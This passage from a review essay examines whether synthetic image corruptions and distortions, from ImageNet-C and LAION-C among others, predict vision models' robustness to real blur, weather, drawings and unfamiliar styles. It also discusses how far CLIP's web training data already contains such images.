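The models rank almost identically on artificial and real blur. Only two pairs clearly swap places, AugMix with DeepAugment and self-attention with style transfer. The models in each pair differ by 0.2 points on real blur, or two photographs out of 1,000. Adversarial training, the only method that worsened performance on artificial blur, also worsened it on real blur.

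The sizes of the gains agree much less well. For the eight networks without adversarial training, r is 0.96 and the slope is 0.33, so a gain of 10 points on artificial blur goes with a gain of about 3 on real blur. Including the adversarially trained network lowers r to 0.88 and raises the slope to 0.63.

The lower slope, which leaves out the adversarially trained network, is the better guide for judging a training method. The other eight networks have similar errors on undamaged ImageNet pictures, between 22.4% and 25.4%, while the adversarially trained one gets 46.2% wrong. If it followed the line through the other eight, its error on real blur would be about 61%, but it is 71.6%. It is a weaker classifier in general, so including it mixes that weakness with the effect of blur.

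The eight networks' similar standard accuracies also make this correlation better evidence than most correlations between robustness scores, because differences in general quality can't explain much of it. Eight is still a small number, and if the networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for r would run from about 0.8 to 0.99. But the result doesn't depend on the best network, which combines DeepAugment and AugMix. Without it, r is still 0.94 and the slope is 0.39.

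The slope may be low partly because blur causes only some of the errors on the real photographs. A blurry picture of a dog may also be dark or badly framed, and better handling of blur doesn't help with that. The slope also depends on severity. ImageNet-C averages over five severities, including very strong ones on which a standard network can improve a lot, whereas many real photographs may be only slightly out of focus.

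Training on images that resemble the filters' output could also inflate the gains on artificial blur. AugMix lowered the error on artificial motion blur by 15 points but on defocus blur by only 9, which fits Mintun and colleagues' point that AugMix's overlaid copies resemble motion blur. Extra pretraining, which does not imitate any of the filters, was 5 points worse than AugMix on artificial blur but only 0.4 points worse on real blur. Someone choosing between the two by their scores on artificial blur would pick the better one but greatly overestimate its advantage on real blur.

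Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a "controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". Their data support this for ranking models on blur, but only four of the benchmark's fifteen corruptions are blurs, and the experiment included no real snow, fog or sensor noise.

### Road scenes in bad weather and at night

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial with real weather, but for a different task. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class such as "road", "car" or "person" to every pixel in a picture. The usual score starts from the intersection over union of each class:

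IoU = (pixels that both the model and the correct labelling assign to the class) / (pixels that either of them assigns to it).

If a model labels 900 pixels as "person", 1,000 pixels actually belong to a person, and 800 pixels are in both groups, the IoU is 800 / 1,100, or 0.73. The mean IoU is the average over all classes.

All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street pictures taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. For this data set, the team lists 26 combinations of an architecture and a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. They applied the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C to the 500 Cityscapes validation pictures at severity three, because earlier work had found severity one too weak for street scenes and severity five too strong. They then tested the same models on ACDC, a set of real street pictures taken in fog,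 rain, snow and at night.

The table shows the correlations between the models' scores on the artificial and real pictures. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two randomly chosen models, the one with the better artificial score also does better on the real pictures. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The conversion assumes that the two scores are jointly normal.

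| Artificial test | Real test | r | Chance of picking the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Artificial snow is a good stand-in for real snow, while artificial fog and brightness are hardly better than guessing. The brightness result isn't surprising, because the filter lightens the whole picture, whereas a street at night is mostly dark, with glare from lamps and headlights. ImageNet-C has no darkness filter, so brightness was the closest available match for night. It has no rain filter either, so the table has no comparison for rain.

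The fog filter's failure is more serious because its designers meant it to imitate fog, though it does not account for distance. Frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, even though the frost filter only overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice crystals. This comparison is uncertain because it uses only 26 models, and they are not independent, since six are different sizes of one design, SegFormer. Even if the models were independent, the confidence intervals would run from about 0.40 to 0.85 for frost and from −0.04 to 0.65 for fog.

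These correlations are between raw scores, so they may partly reflect the models' general quality, as with the drops in accuracy that Laugros and colleagues correlated. General quality can't be the whole explanation, because then the correlation for fog should also have been high. But to know how much the average over corruptions adds to an ordinary test, one would also have to correlate the scores on undamaged Cityscapes pictures with those on ACDC.

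When the team used each model's worst score on any of the 15 corruptions instead of its average, the correlation with ACDC was slightly higher. The worst and average scores correlated very closely with each other, so this is little reason to prefer either. Using two other accuracy measures in place of mean IoU gave correlations between 0.69 and 0.86, which shows that the overall result doesn't depend on the scoring formula.

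Agnihotri and colleagues infer from the correlation of 0.759 that "we do not need to go into the wild" to collect shifted pictures. Their own results for fog and night contradict this, and they later write that artificial corruptions are "not universally reliable" across types. A developer who wants a rough overall ranking of segmentation models could use the average, but one who cares about fog would need pictures of real fog. The correlations also do not measure how large the losses are, since they would be the same if real snow lowered every model's score by twice as much as artificial snow.

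A larger study, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), repeats the claim that artificial corruptions can serve as a proxy for real shifts. It covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors in 6,139 evaluations. But it comes from the same two institutes and lists Agnihotri as its contact, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It also tests object detectors only on artificial corruptions, so it can't show whether the claim holds for object detection.

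### From street scenes to single objects

The results on street scenes are only indirect evidence about image classifiers, because the two tasks depend on different information. A segmentation model loses points whenever it misplaces the boundary between road and pavement, and real snow can hide that boundary completely. A classifier has to name one main object and doesn't need its exact outline. Blur that moves every edge by a few pixels could therefore harm segmentation but not classification. Segmentation models can also rely on the layout of a street, with the road at the bottom and the sky at the top, whereas a classifier of assorted photographs has no such common layout to rely on.

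The training data differ just as much. Cityscapes has 2,975 training pictures of streets in ordinary weather, so heavy snow is almost certainly new to a model trained only on them. ImageNet has 1.2 million varied photographs, some of which probably show snow or mist. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* warns that findings about classifiers may not transfer to segmentation, because the architectures and training objectives differ. Findings about segmentation may not transfer to classifiers for the same reasons.

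Still, the fog result should worry people who use the filter to test classifiers. It shows that a plausible imitation can fail even when the real and artificial images show the same kind of scene. The blur results can't offset this, because blur and fog degrade images in different ways.

### Generated and collected drawings

A direct comparison for drawings would test many models on cartoons and pencil drawings made from ImageNet photographs, and on cartoons and sketches that people drew. Wang and colleagues collected their sketches independently of ImageNet's photographs, so one can compare only the models' overall scores.

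Salvador and Oberman supply the generated half of it. Their table has eight networks but no collected drawings, so the other half has to come from other papers, which have few networks in common with theirs:

| Network | Generated cartoons | ImageNet-R | Generated pencil drawings | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39.1% | | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.0% | 36.1% | 23.7% | 24.1% |
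| ResNeXt-101 | 62.4% | 42.5% | 31.8% | |

Wherever two networks can be compared, they rank in the same order on artificial and real images, and accuracy on generated pencil drawings is close to accuracy on collected sketches. But this is very weak evidence, because the three networks differ so much in general quality that they would rank in this order on nearly any test.

Even comparing all eight networks would be of limited use, because their order on the generated cartoons is almost the same as on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The clearest exception is DenseNet-121, which is 1.7 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs but 3.1 points more accurate on cartoons and 3.9 on pencil drawings. If DenseNet-121 also did better than ResNet-50 on drawings by people, that would be weak evidence that the generated sets measure something beyond standard accuracy.

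*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* compared scores on ImageNet-R with scores on the adapted DomainNet pictures, which include paintings, clip art and sketches. The correlation was above 0.8 for every style, but almost zero for the ordinary photographs in the "Real" group. Different collections of renditions thus seem to measure something in common that a collection of photographs does not. A generated set that is a good substitute for human-made renditions should correlate with them about as strongly.

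Accuracy on stylised photographs appears not to correlate with accuracy on real artwork. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet, but by different methods. Results on most of the tests correlated with one another, including those on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the artificial corruptions. The exceptions were an adversarial attack and Stylized-ImageNet.

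Some of their adversarially trained networks show how the scores can diverge. Going down the table, the adversarial training gets stronger:

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.2% | 37.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| Adversarial training | 73.2% | 43.9% | 38.9% | 24.2% |
| Adversarial training | 62.8% | 41.8% | 37.0% | 20.9% |
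| Adversarial training | 56.1% | 39.0% | 33.1% | 17.2% |

The network in the third row does almost 5 points better than the standard network on stylised pictures but 3 points worse on collected sketches. The network in the last row is slightly better on stylised pictures and clearly worse on both collected sets.

The number of classes may explain much of this. Gavrikov and Keuper used a version of Stylized-ImageNet with 16 broad categories, while ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet-Sketch has all 1,000. A network that can no longer tell dog breeds apart would lose no accuracy on the 16-category test for that reason, but would lose a lot on ImageNet-Sketch. Scoring all three sets on the same broad categories would show whether the stylised images themselves are responsible.

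The same study found a similar result to the one for frost and fog. ImageNet-C-bar, which uses warps, sparkles and wave patterns, had an average correlation of 0.83 with the other tests, excluding Stylized-ImageNet and the adversarial attack. Even the weakest of these correlations was moderately strong, so ImageNet-C-bar correlated with both collections of renditions, although its pictures look nothing like drawings. However, standard ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79, so most of this agreement may again come from the classifiers' general quality.

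### Corruptions that use depth

One response to the poor result for fog is to build a better fog filter. In 2022, Kar and colleagues introduced 3D Common Corruptions, which account for how far away each part of a scene is. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses eight of them: fog, low light, camera noise, reduced colour, blur from focusing too near or too far, and blur from moving the camera sideways or forwards.

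Depth matters for fog because distance determines how much light gets through. In the standard physical model, an object with brightness J at distance d appears with brightness

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

A is the brightness of the fog, β is its density and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. With β at 0.03 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. A filter that ignores depth fades both cars by the same amount, so at any severity setting the nearby car is too hard to see, the distant one is too easy to see, or both.

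Blur similarly depends on depth. When a camera focuses on something close, the subject stays sharp and the background blurs. When the camera moves forwards, nearby things streak more than distant ones. An ordinary blur filter applies the same blur to the whole picture.

This greater realism probably matters more for streets than for typical ImageNet pictures. If a single dog fills most of the frame, nearly all of the dog is at the same distance from the camera, so t is almost constant across it. A uniform fog filter at the right strength would be nearly correct, except in the background. An ordinary photograph also doesn't record depth, so a program has to estimate it, and a mistake can put fog in front of the dog's head but not its body.

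Fog that accounts for depth may look more realistic without better predicting how models perform in real fog. A simple test would be to run the segmentation models on depth-aware fog and correlate their scores with those on real fog. To be worth the effort, the new filter should beat both the old fog filter's correlation of 0.349 and the frost filter's 0.680, since frost needs no depth information. Agnihotri and colleagues name 3D Common Corruptions as a direction for future work. Its low-light corruption would be worth including, since it imitates night much more plausibly than a brightness filter does.

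### Visual realism and predictive validity

A filter can predict well even if its pictures look unrealistic to people, as long as it disturbs the features that models rely on in about the same way as the real condition does. Agnihotri and colleagues note that snow-filtered pictures look different from real snow to a human observer, yet snow had the highest correlation in their study. Small differences between filters can also matter, as with Taori and colleagues' two versions of the brightness filter.

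Realism is most useful for estimating the size of an effect. A filter can be far too strong and still rank models correctly, as long as it degrades all the models' performance in proportion. But to predict how many more errors a classifier will make in fog, a tester has to match the density of the fog, the distance of the objects and the effect on the camera, because each changes the error rate. A realistic model of the scene also has measurable parameters, such as visibility in metres, whereas a filter setting such as "severity three" has no meaning outside the test.

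A realistic filter is also more likely to keep predicting performance when new kinds of model appear. The frost filter may predict performance in fog only because the 26 models share a sensitivity to low contrast or covered edges. If a later architecture loses that sensitivity under the frost filter but not in fog, or the reverse, the correlation could vanish. A filter that reproduces what fog does to light should depend less on this coincidence, though it can still fail if it leaves out something important.

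Where labelled pictures of the real condition exist, even a small set can show how much of a gain on artificial deformations carries over, which making the deformations more realistic cannot. The 1,000 blurry photographs showed that gains on artificial blur shrink to about a third on real blur. They were too few to separate models whose error rates differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, because an error rate near 55% measured on 1,000 pictures has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A developer could therefore use a filter to compare many candidates with little effort, then test the best few on real photographs to measure the improvement.

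## Whether the deformations are still new to models trained on web images

A score on deformed images is evidence about unfamiliar input only if the model's training data did not include similar deformations. Drawings were new to models trained on ImageNet because its annotators had instructions to leave them out. The web collections used to train newer models had no such rule. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, contains drawings, blurred photographs and badly compressed files.

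Hendrycks and colleagues ran into this problem with ImageNet-R when they tested a ResNeXt-101 trained first on about a billion Instagram pictures, with hashtags as labels, and then on ImageNet. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same architecture trained without the Instagram pictures. Instagram users post a lot of artwork, and the team had no reason to believe that anyone had filtered it out. They wrote that they could not determine whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this model without seeing the training pictures.

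Their results on corruptions also suggest that the content of the Instagram pictures mattered. On the same architecture, DeepAugment with AugMix had a mean corruption error of 44.5, better than the 51.7 from Instagram pretraining. But its error on renditions was 47.9%, far worse than with Instagram pretraining. A training set full of renditions would explain why Instagram pretraining helped so much more on them.

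As a control, Hendrycks and colleagues cite pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet, which lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by only 1 point. But that version has 14 million pictures rather than a billion, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the amount of data and its content. Separating them requires changing what a web collection contains while keeping its size about the same.

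### Removing the most similar pictures

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this for CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They started with a deduplicated set of about 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training set.

They measured the similarity of a test picture and a training picture, on a scale from −1 to 1, by comparing the internal descriptions that a CLIP model computes for them. Similar pictures usually share both content and style. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP labelled 69% of sketches correctly if LAION contained a near duplicate, but only 35% of those whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38. This doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, because a clear, typical sketch may be both easier to recognise and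 more widely copied.

To test the effect directly, they found the closest ImageNet training picture for each test picture:

s*(t) = max over x in ImageNet of s(t, x).

They then deleted every web picture x for which s(t, x) > s*(t) for some test picture t. After this step, the web collection contained nothing closer to a test picture than ImageNet already did. They trained a new CLIP model on each pruned collection:

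| Training pictures | Pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned for six test sets together | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points, or 10.8% of the original accuracy. The team estimates that an ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would reach about 14% on them. CLIP's lead over such a model was therefore about 36 points before pruning and 31 after, so the closest pictures explain only a small part of that lead.

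But the pruning left many drawings in the training data. Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a sketch of a teapot is a photograph of a teapot on a white background, with a similarity of 0.6. A web sketch of a similar teapot, with a similarity of 0.8, is deleted. A sketch of a bicycle, at 0.3, stays, and a model can still learn from it what pencil lines look like. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that they did not measure performance on a truly unseen domain. They leave open whether CLIP might recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

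### Removing all renditions

The following year, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural if they had fine, realistic texture, as renditions if they had flat or simplified texture, and as ambiguous if they were collages or mostly text. They used these labels to train and test programs that sort the rest.

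The team set the programs' thresholds so that 98% of the pictures sorted into a group belonged there, judging by a labelled validation sample. With these thresholds, they found that at least 7.9% of the LAION pictures were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. In the collection that the 2023 study had pruned for six test sets, the share was still at least 6.4%, and about three quarters of the detectable renditions remained.

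They then built LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions, and trained CLIP models on equal numbers of pictures from different sources. They also removed stray photographs from the rendition test sets and stray renditions from the others. These are average accuracies on the cleaned sets:

| 57 million training pictures | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
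|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The strict filter discarded most of LAION, including many ordinary photographs, but replacing 13 million of the remaining photographs with renditions restored the lost accuracy, so a loss of variety among the photographs can't be the main reason for the drop.

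The filter probably missed some renditions. If the 98% precision holds for the whole collection, about a million pictures in LAION-Natural aren't clear photographs, and a model trained without them might score lower than 17.8%. Still, 17.8% is far above guessing, so CLIP does learn something about renditions from photographs alone. The team also found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

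Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the 2024 result as a direct challenge to the 2023 study. The two sets of measurements are compatible, but the 2024 result contradicts the earlier interpretation that CLIP had learned features that generalise well beyond its data. CLIP's performance depends little on close copies of the test pictures and a great deal on the presence of their style in the training data. Neither experiment settles the question about cats and dogs, because the 2023 study left in many sketches of every kind of object and the 2024 study removed them all. Training on renditions of half the classes and testing on the other half would settle it.

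CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R is therefore poor evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar style, though it does show that CLIP can handle cartoons, which may be all a user wants to know. Any advantage CLIP has on three other distribution shifts, ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, does not come from renditions, because the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness on them as models trained on unfiltered LAION pictures.

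These models are much weaker than the best CLIP models, so their results may not hold at larger scale. As the training sets grew from 4 to 57 million pictures, the accuracy of the model trained on photographs stayed at about 0.4 times its counterpart's on most rendition sets. The team expects this ratio to hold for larger collections too, but that is an extrapolation.

They also expect similar results for other kinds of picture, but did not repeat the experiment with blur, noise or compression. Web collections contain blurred, noisy and compressed images, but researchers do not know how much accuracy depends on them.

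### Unlearning a domain

Retraining CLIP is expensive, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, tried to make a finished CLIP model forget. They chose the pictures in DomainNet. A small added classifier tried to tell the model's internal descriptions of DomainNet pictures from its descriptions of random noise. The training changed CLIP so that this classifier failed, while 595,000 ordinary captioned pictures helped CLIP keep its other abilities. The middle column gives the effect of training on those captioned pictures alone:

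| Test pictures | Original CLIP | Captioned pictures only | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet, sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet, photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7% | 56.8% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Average of 33 data sets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

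Son and colleagues take the large losses on DomainNet as a sign that the unlearning worked. But compared with the middle column, accuracy fell by less than 1 point on ImageNet-Sketch and by 3 points on ImageNet's photographs. A model that had forgotten what sketches look like should have lost much more on ImageNet-Sketch. The procedure seems to have damaged something specific to DomainNet, along with some general ability, so it is a poor substitute for never having seen a sketch. The team call it an approximation.

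They also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and compared its results on the 33 data sets with a score for how unusual each set was relative to ImageNet. The correlation was −0.756, so CLIP did worse on more unusual sets. The score averages a measure for the pictures with one for the class names. On its own, the picture measure had a correlation of only −0.099, compared with −0.608 for the class names. CLIP thus struggled mostly with unfamiliar classes, and the result is little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar-looking pictures. The score also measures distance from ImageNet, so a set rated as unusual may still be familiar to CLIP from the web.

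### Six new distortions

A different response is to leave the training data alone and invent deformations that the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, did this with six distortions, each at five levels:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the photograph with other pictures of a similar average colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph as short, bent, roughly vertical strokes in the local colours.
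- Glitched moves random blocks of the picture sideways and shifts the colour channels against one another.
- Luminance Checkerboard divides the picture into a 14 × 14 grid and changes the brightness of the cells in a checkerboard pattern.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures.
- Stickers scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.

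The team grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and tool, and distorted 273 validation pictures from each category. They removed by hand any pictures that also contained an object from another category. The finished set has 131,040 pictures. They tuned the distortion strengths so that at the highest level either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess.

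The study tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. For comparison, 19 students completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. In each trial, a student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. Earlier experiments by Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for only 0.2 seconds.

To check whether the pictures still contain enough information to identify the object, Li and colleagues took ViT-H, a large transformer pretrained on two billion LAION pictures, and trained it further on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. The table gives its accuracy before and after, next to that of EVA-G, the model with the highest average, and the best person for each distortion:

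| Distortion | EVA-G | Best person | ViT-H | ViT-H after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 58.0% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 53.6% | 55.3% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.7% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2% | 63.4% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Average | 67.5% | 55.2% | 57.3% | 87.7% |

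With practice, ViT-H learned to classify most of the pictures, so the deformations must leave much of the information intact. The strongest levels are an exception, and ViT-H still got 52% wrong at the highest level of Mosaic. The figures for Stickers and Geometric Shapes are less certain, because the paper's breakdown by level implies starting accuracies of about 45% and 12%, not the 24.6% and 64.4% given here.

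This check, like the similar one on Stylized-ImageNet, doesn't establish that the deformations preserve the images' labels. Li and colleagues suspect that the network trained on the deformed images used cues that people would not.

### People and models on LAION-C

The best models match or nearly match the best people on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, and clearly beat them on the other three distortions. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, because people used to do much better than models on distorted pictures.

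The "best person" score of 55.2% is the average of the best results on the six distortions. No individual scored 55.2%, since each student saw only two distortions, and about six people judged each one. The average over all participants was 47.0%, so the general-purpose models GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini (50.2%) also scored above the average person in this experiment.

EVA-G's lead depends on the distortions that hide the object or change its brightness. Stickers covers about 66% of the object at the weakest level and about 92% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suggest that models then use whatever remains of the background, such as water around a boat. A model could therefore do better on Stickers because it relies on the background, which would hurt it on photographs with unusual backgrounds, such as a cow at the beach.

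EVA-G was also pretrained to fill in hidden patches of pictures, which Li and colleagues mention as a possible reason for its success with covered objects. Searching its training pictures for stickers would not reveal this training. Whether a deformation is new to a model therefore depends on how the model was trained, including any masking and augmentation, as well as on the collected pictures.

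The LAION-C team reports that models and people made different mistakes, with error consistencies between 0 and 0.4 in the text (the caption to their plot gives 0.15 to 0.45). They infer that the best models use different strategies from people. But only one person judged each picture, so the experiment can't show how consistent people are with each other. On the cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues found a consistency of only 0.33 between people. Without the same figure for LAION-C, it's hard to say whether 0.4 is low.

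*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether newer models, including GPT-5.4, can identify the distortion in a picture. The best model answered 61.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. A model can fail to recognise motion blur and still name the blurred object, so these results don't show how well the models would do on LAION-C.

### Difficulty as evidence of novelty

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that the distortions in LAION-C are newer to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found images that look similar. Models do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, even when both use the same 16 categories. LAION-C's FID from LAION is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

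The search found noise, blur and similar damage in LAION, but the main text describes no equivalent search for the new distortions. Some of them resemble kinds of images already online. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the code for the Glitched distortion was inspired by a public program for making glitch art. The paper's versions may well be stronger or stranger than anything in LAION, but the team would have to search LAION for similar images to find out.

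The argument from difficulty is weaker, because a picture can be hard to recognise for reasons other than unfamiliarity. An object that is 92% covered is difficult to recognise whether or not the model has seen such images before. The strongest mosaics, for example, were still hard for ViT-H after training had made them familiar. The argument also gives odd results when applied to single distortions. It would imply that Luminance Checkerboard is familiar to EVA-G, which scored 97.2% on it, although there's no obvious reason why the web should have more brightness checkerboards than mosaics.

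The team also chose the distortions partly for their difficulty, selecting harder ones after early trials in which current models coped well with simple distortions. A test built this way will be hard for those models whether or not the distortions are new to them, so its difficulty isn't independent evidence of novelty.

Models trained only on ImageNet can help separate the two explanations, because ImageNet-C and LAION-C should both be largely new to them, apart from any augmentation in their training. If these models also scored much lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, the extra difficulty would come from the distortions themselves. Only a larger drop for web-trained models would suggest familiarity with ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 scores 19.9% on LAION-C, so the test is clearly hard for it, but separating the explanations would require scores on both benchmarks for many models of both kinds.

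FID has the advantage of not depending on whether models succeed. But it compares whole collections, so a web collection could be far from LAION-C on average and still contain many similar pictures. If one in a thousand LAION-400M pictures were a mosaic, the collection would contain 400,000 mosaics, but they would barely change the average. Mintun and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a small share of similar training pictures can be enough. It would be better to find each test picture's nearest neighbours in the training data, as the 2023 pruning study did. Part of the distance may also come from the 16 object categories, which could be checked by measuring the FID between the undistorted photographs and LAION.

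The paper's best evidence that the deformations are new to the models is probably the improvement after training on deformed images, although Li and colleagues use this result for another purpose. ViT-H gained 35 points on Mosaic and 42 on Vertical Lines, which suggests that it had not learned to classify such images from its two billion web pictures. A comparison would require training the same network on ImageNet-C's corruptions and checking whether it gains much less.

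Even if LAION-C is new, it ranks models much as ImageNet-C does. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two tests is 0.66, so both tests rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Scores differ more on LAION-C, which helps to separate good models. For example, a CLIP-based ViT-L and a CLIP-based ConvNeXt-B have standard accuracies of 88.3% and 87.6%, but score 57.8% and 42.3% on LAION-C.

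It is unknown whether such a difference matters outside the test. Li and colleagues recommend LAION-C as a proxy for unexpected distortions, but their main results don't compare accuracy on it with accuracy on real shifts. A correlation between LAION-C accuracy and accuracy on ObjectNet or on photographs from a new camera, after allowing for standard accuracy, would be initial evidence that it does.

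### The trade-off between novelty and realism

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images will include any kind of damage that often affects real photographs, so a distortion missing from it is unlikely to appear in users' photographs. A test for web-trained models therefore has to give up some realism to gain novelty. For example, a designer might replace fog, which is realistic but probably familiar to the models, with bent vertical strokes, which are probably new to them but don't resemble anything a camera produces.

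Li and colleagues accept highly artificial distortions in order to test models on something new. An unrealistic distortion can still predict well, as the frost filter seemed to do for real fog, but if it resembles no real condition, the only evidence for its usefulness is a measured correlation.

The trade-off is weaker in specialised fields. Images of tissue samples stained at one hospital, pictures from a new type of sensor and photographs of a factory's own parts can be real and absent from the web. Deformations are less necessary in these fields if the developer can get enough labelled pictures.

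Researchers can also avoid the trade-off by controlling the training data. A cartoon is new to a CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural, yet it is a kind of picture that people really make. However, researchers must train a new model for every domain they want to hold out. Each of the 2024 study's training runs took several days on four or eight A100 processors, even though the models were far smaller than the leading ones. The results also apply to a training method, so a buyer who has a finished model but no access to its training data can't use this approach to learn how that model handles unfamiliar images.

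A published test can also lose its novelty. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but its images are public, and a later dataset collected from the web could include them by accident. Testers could keep some distortions private or invent new ones for each round of testing, though people would have to check again that the objects are still recognisable.
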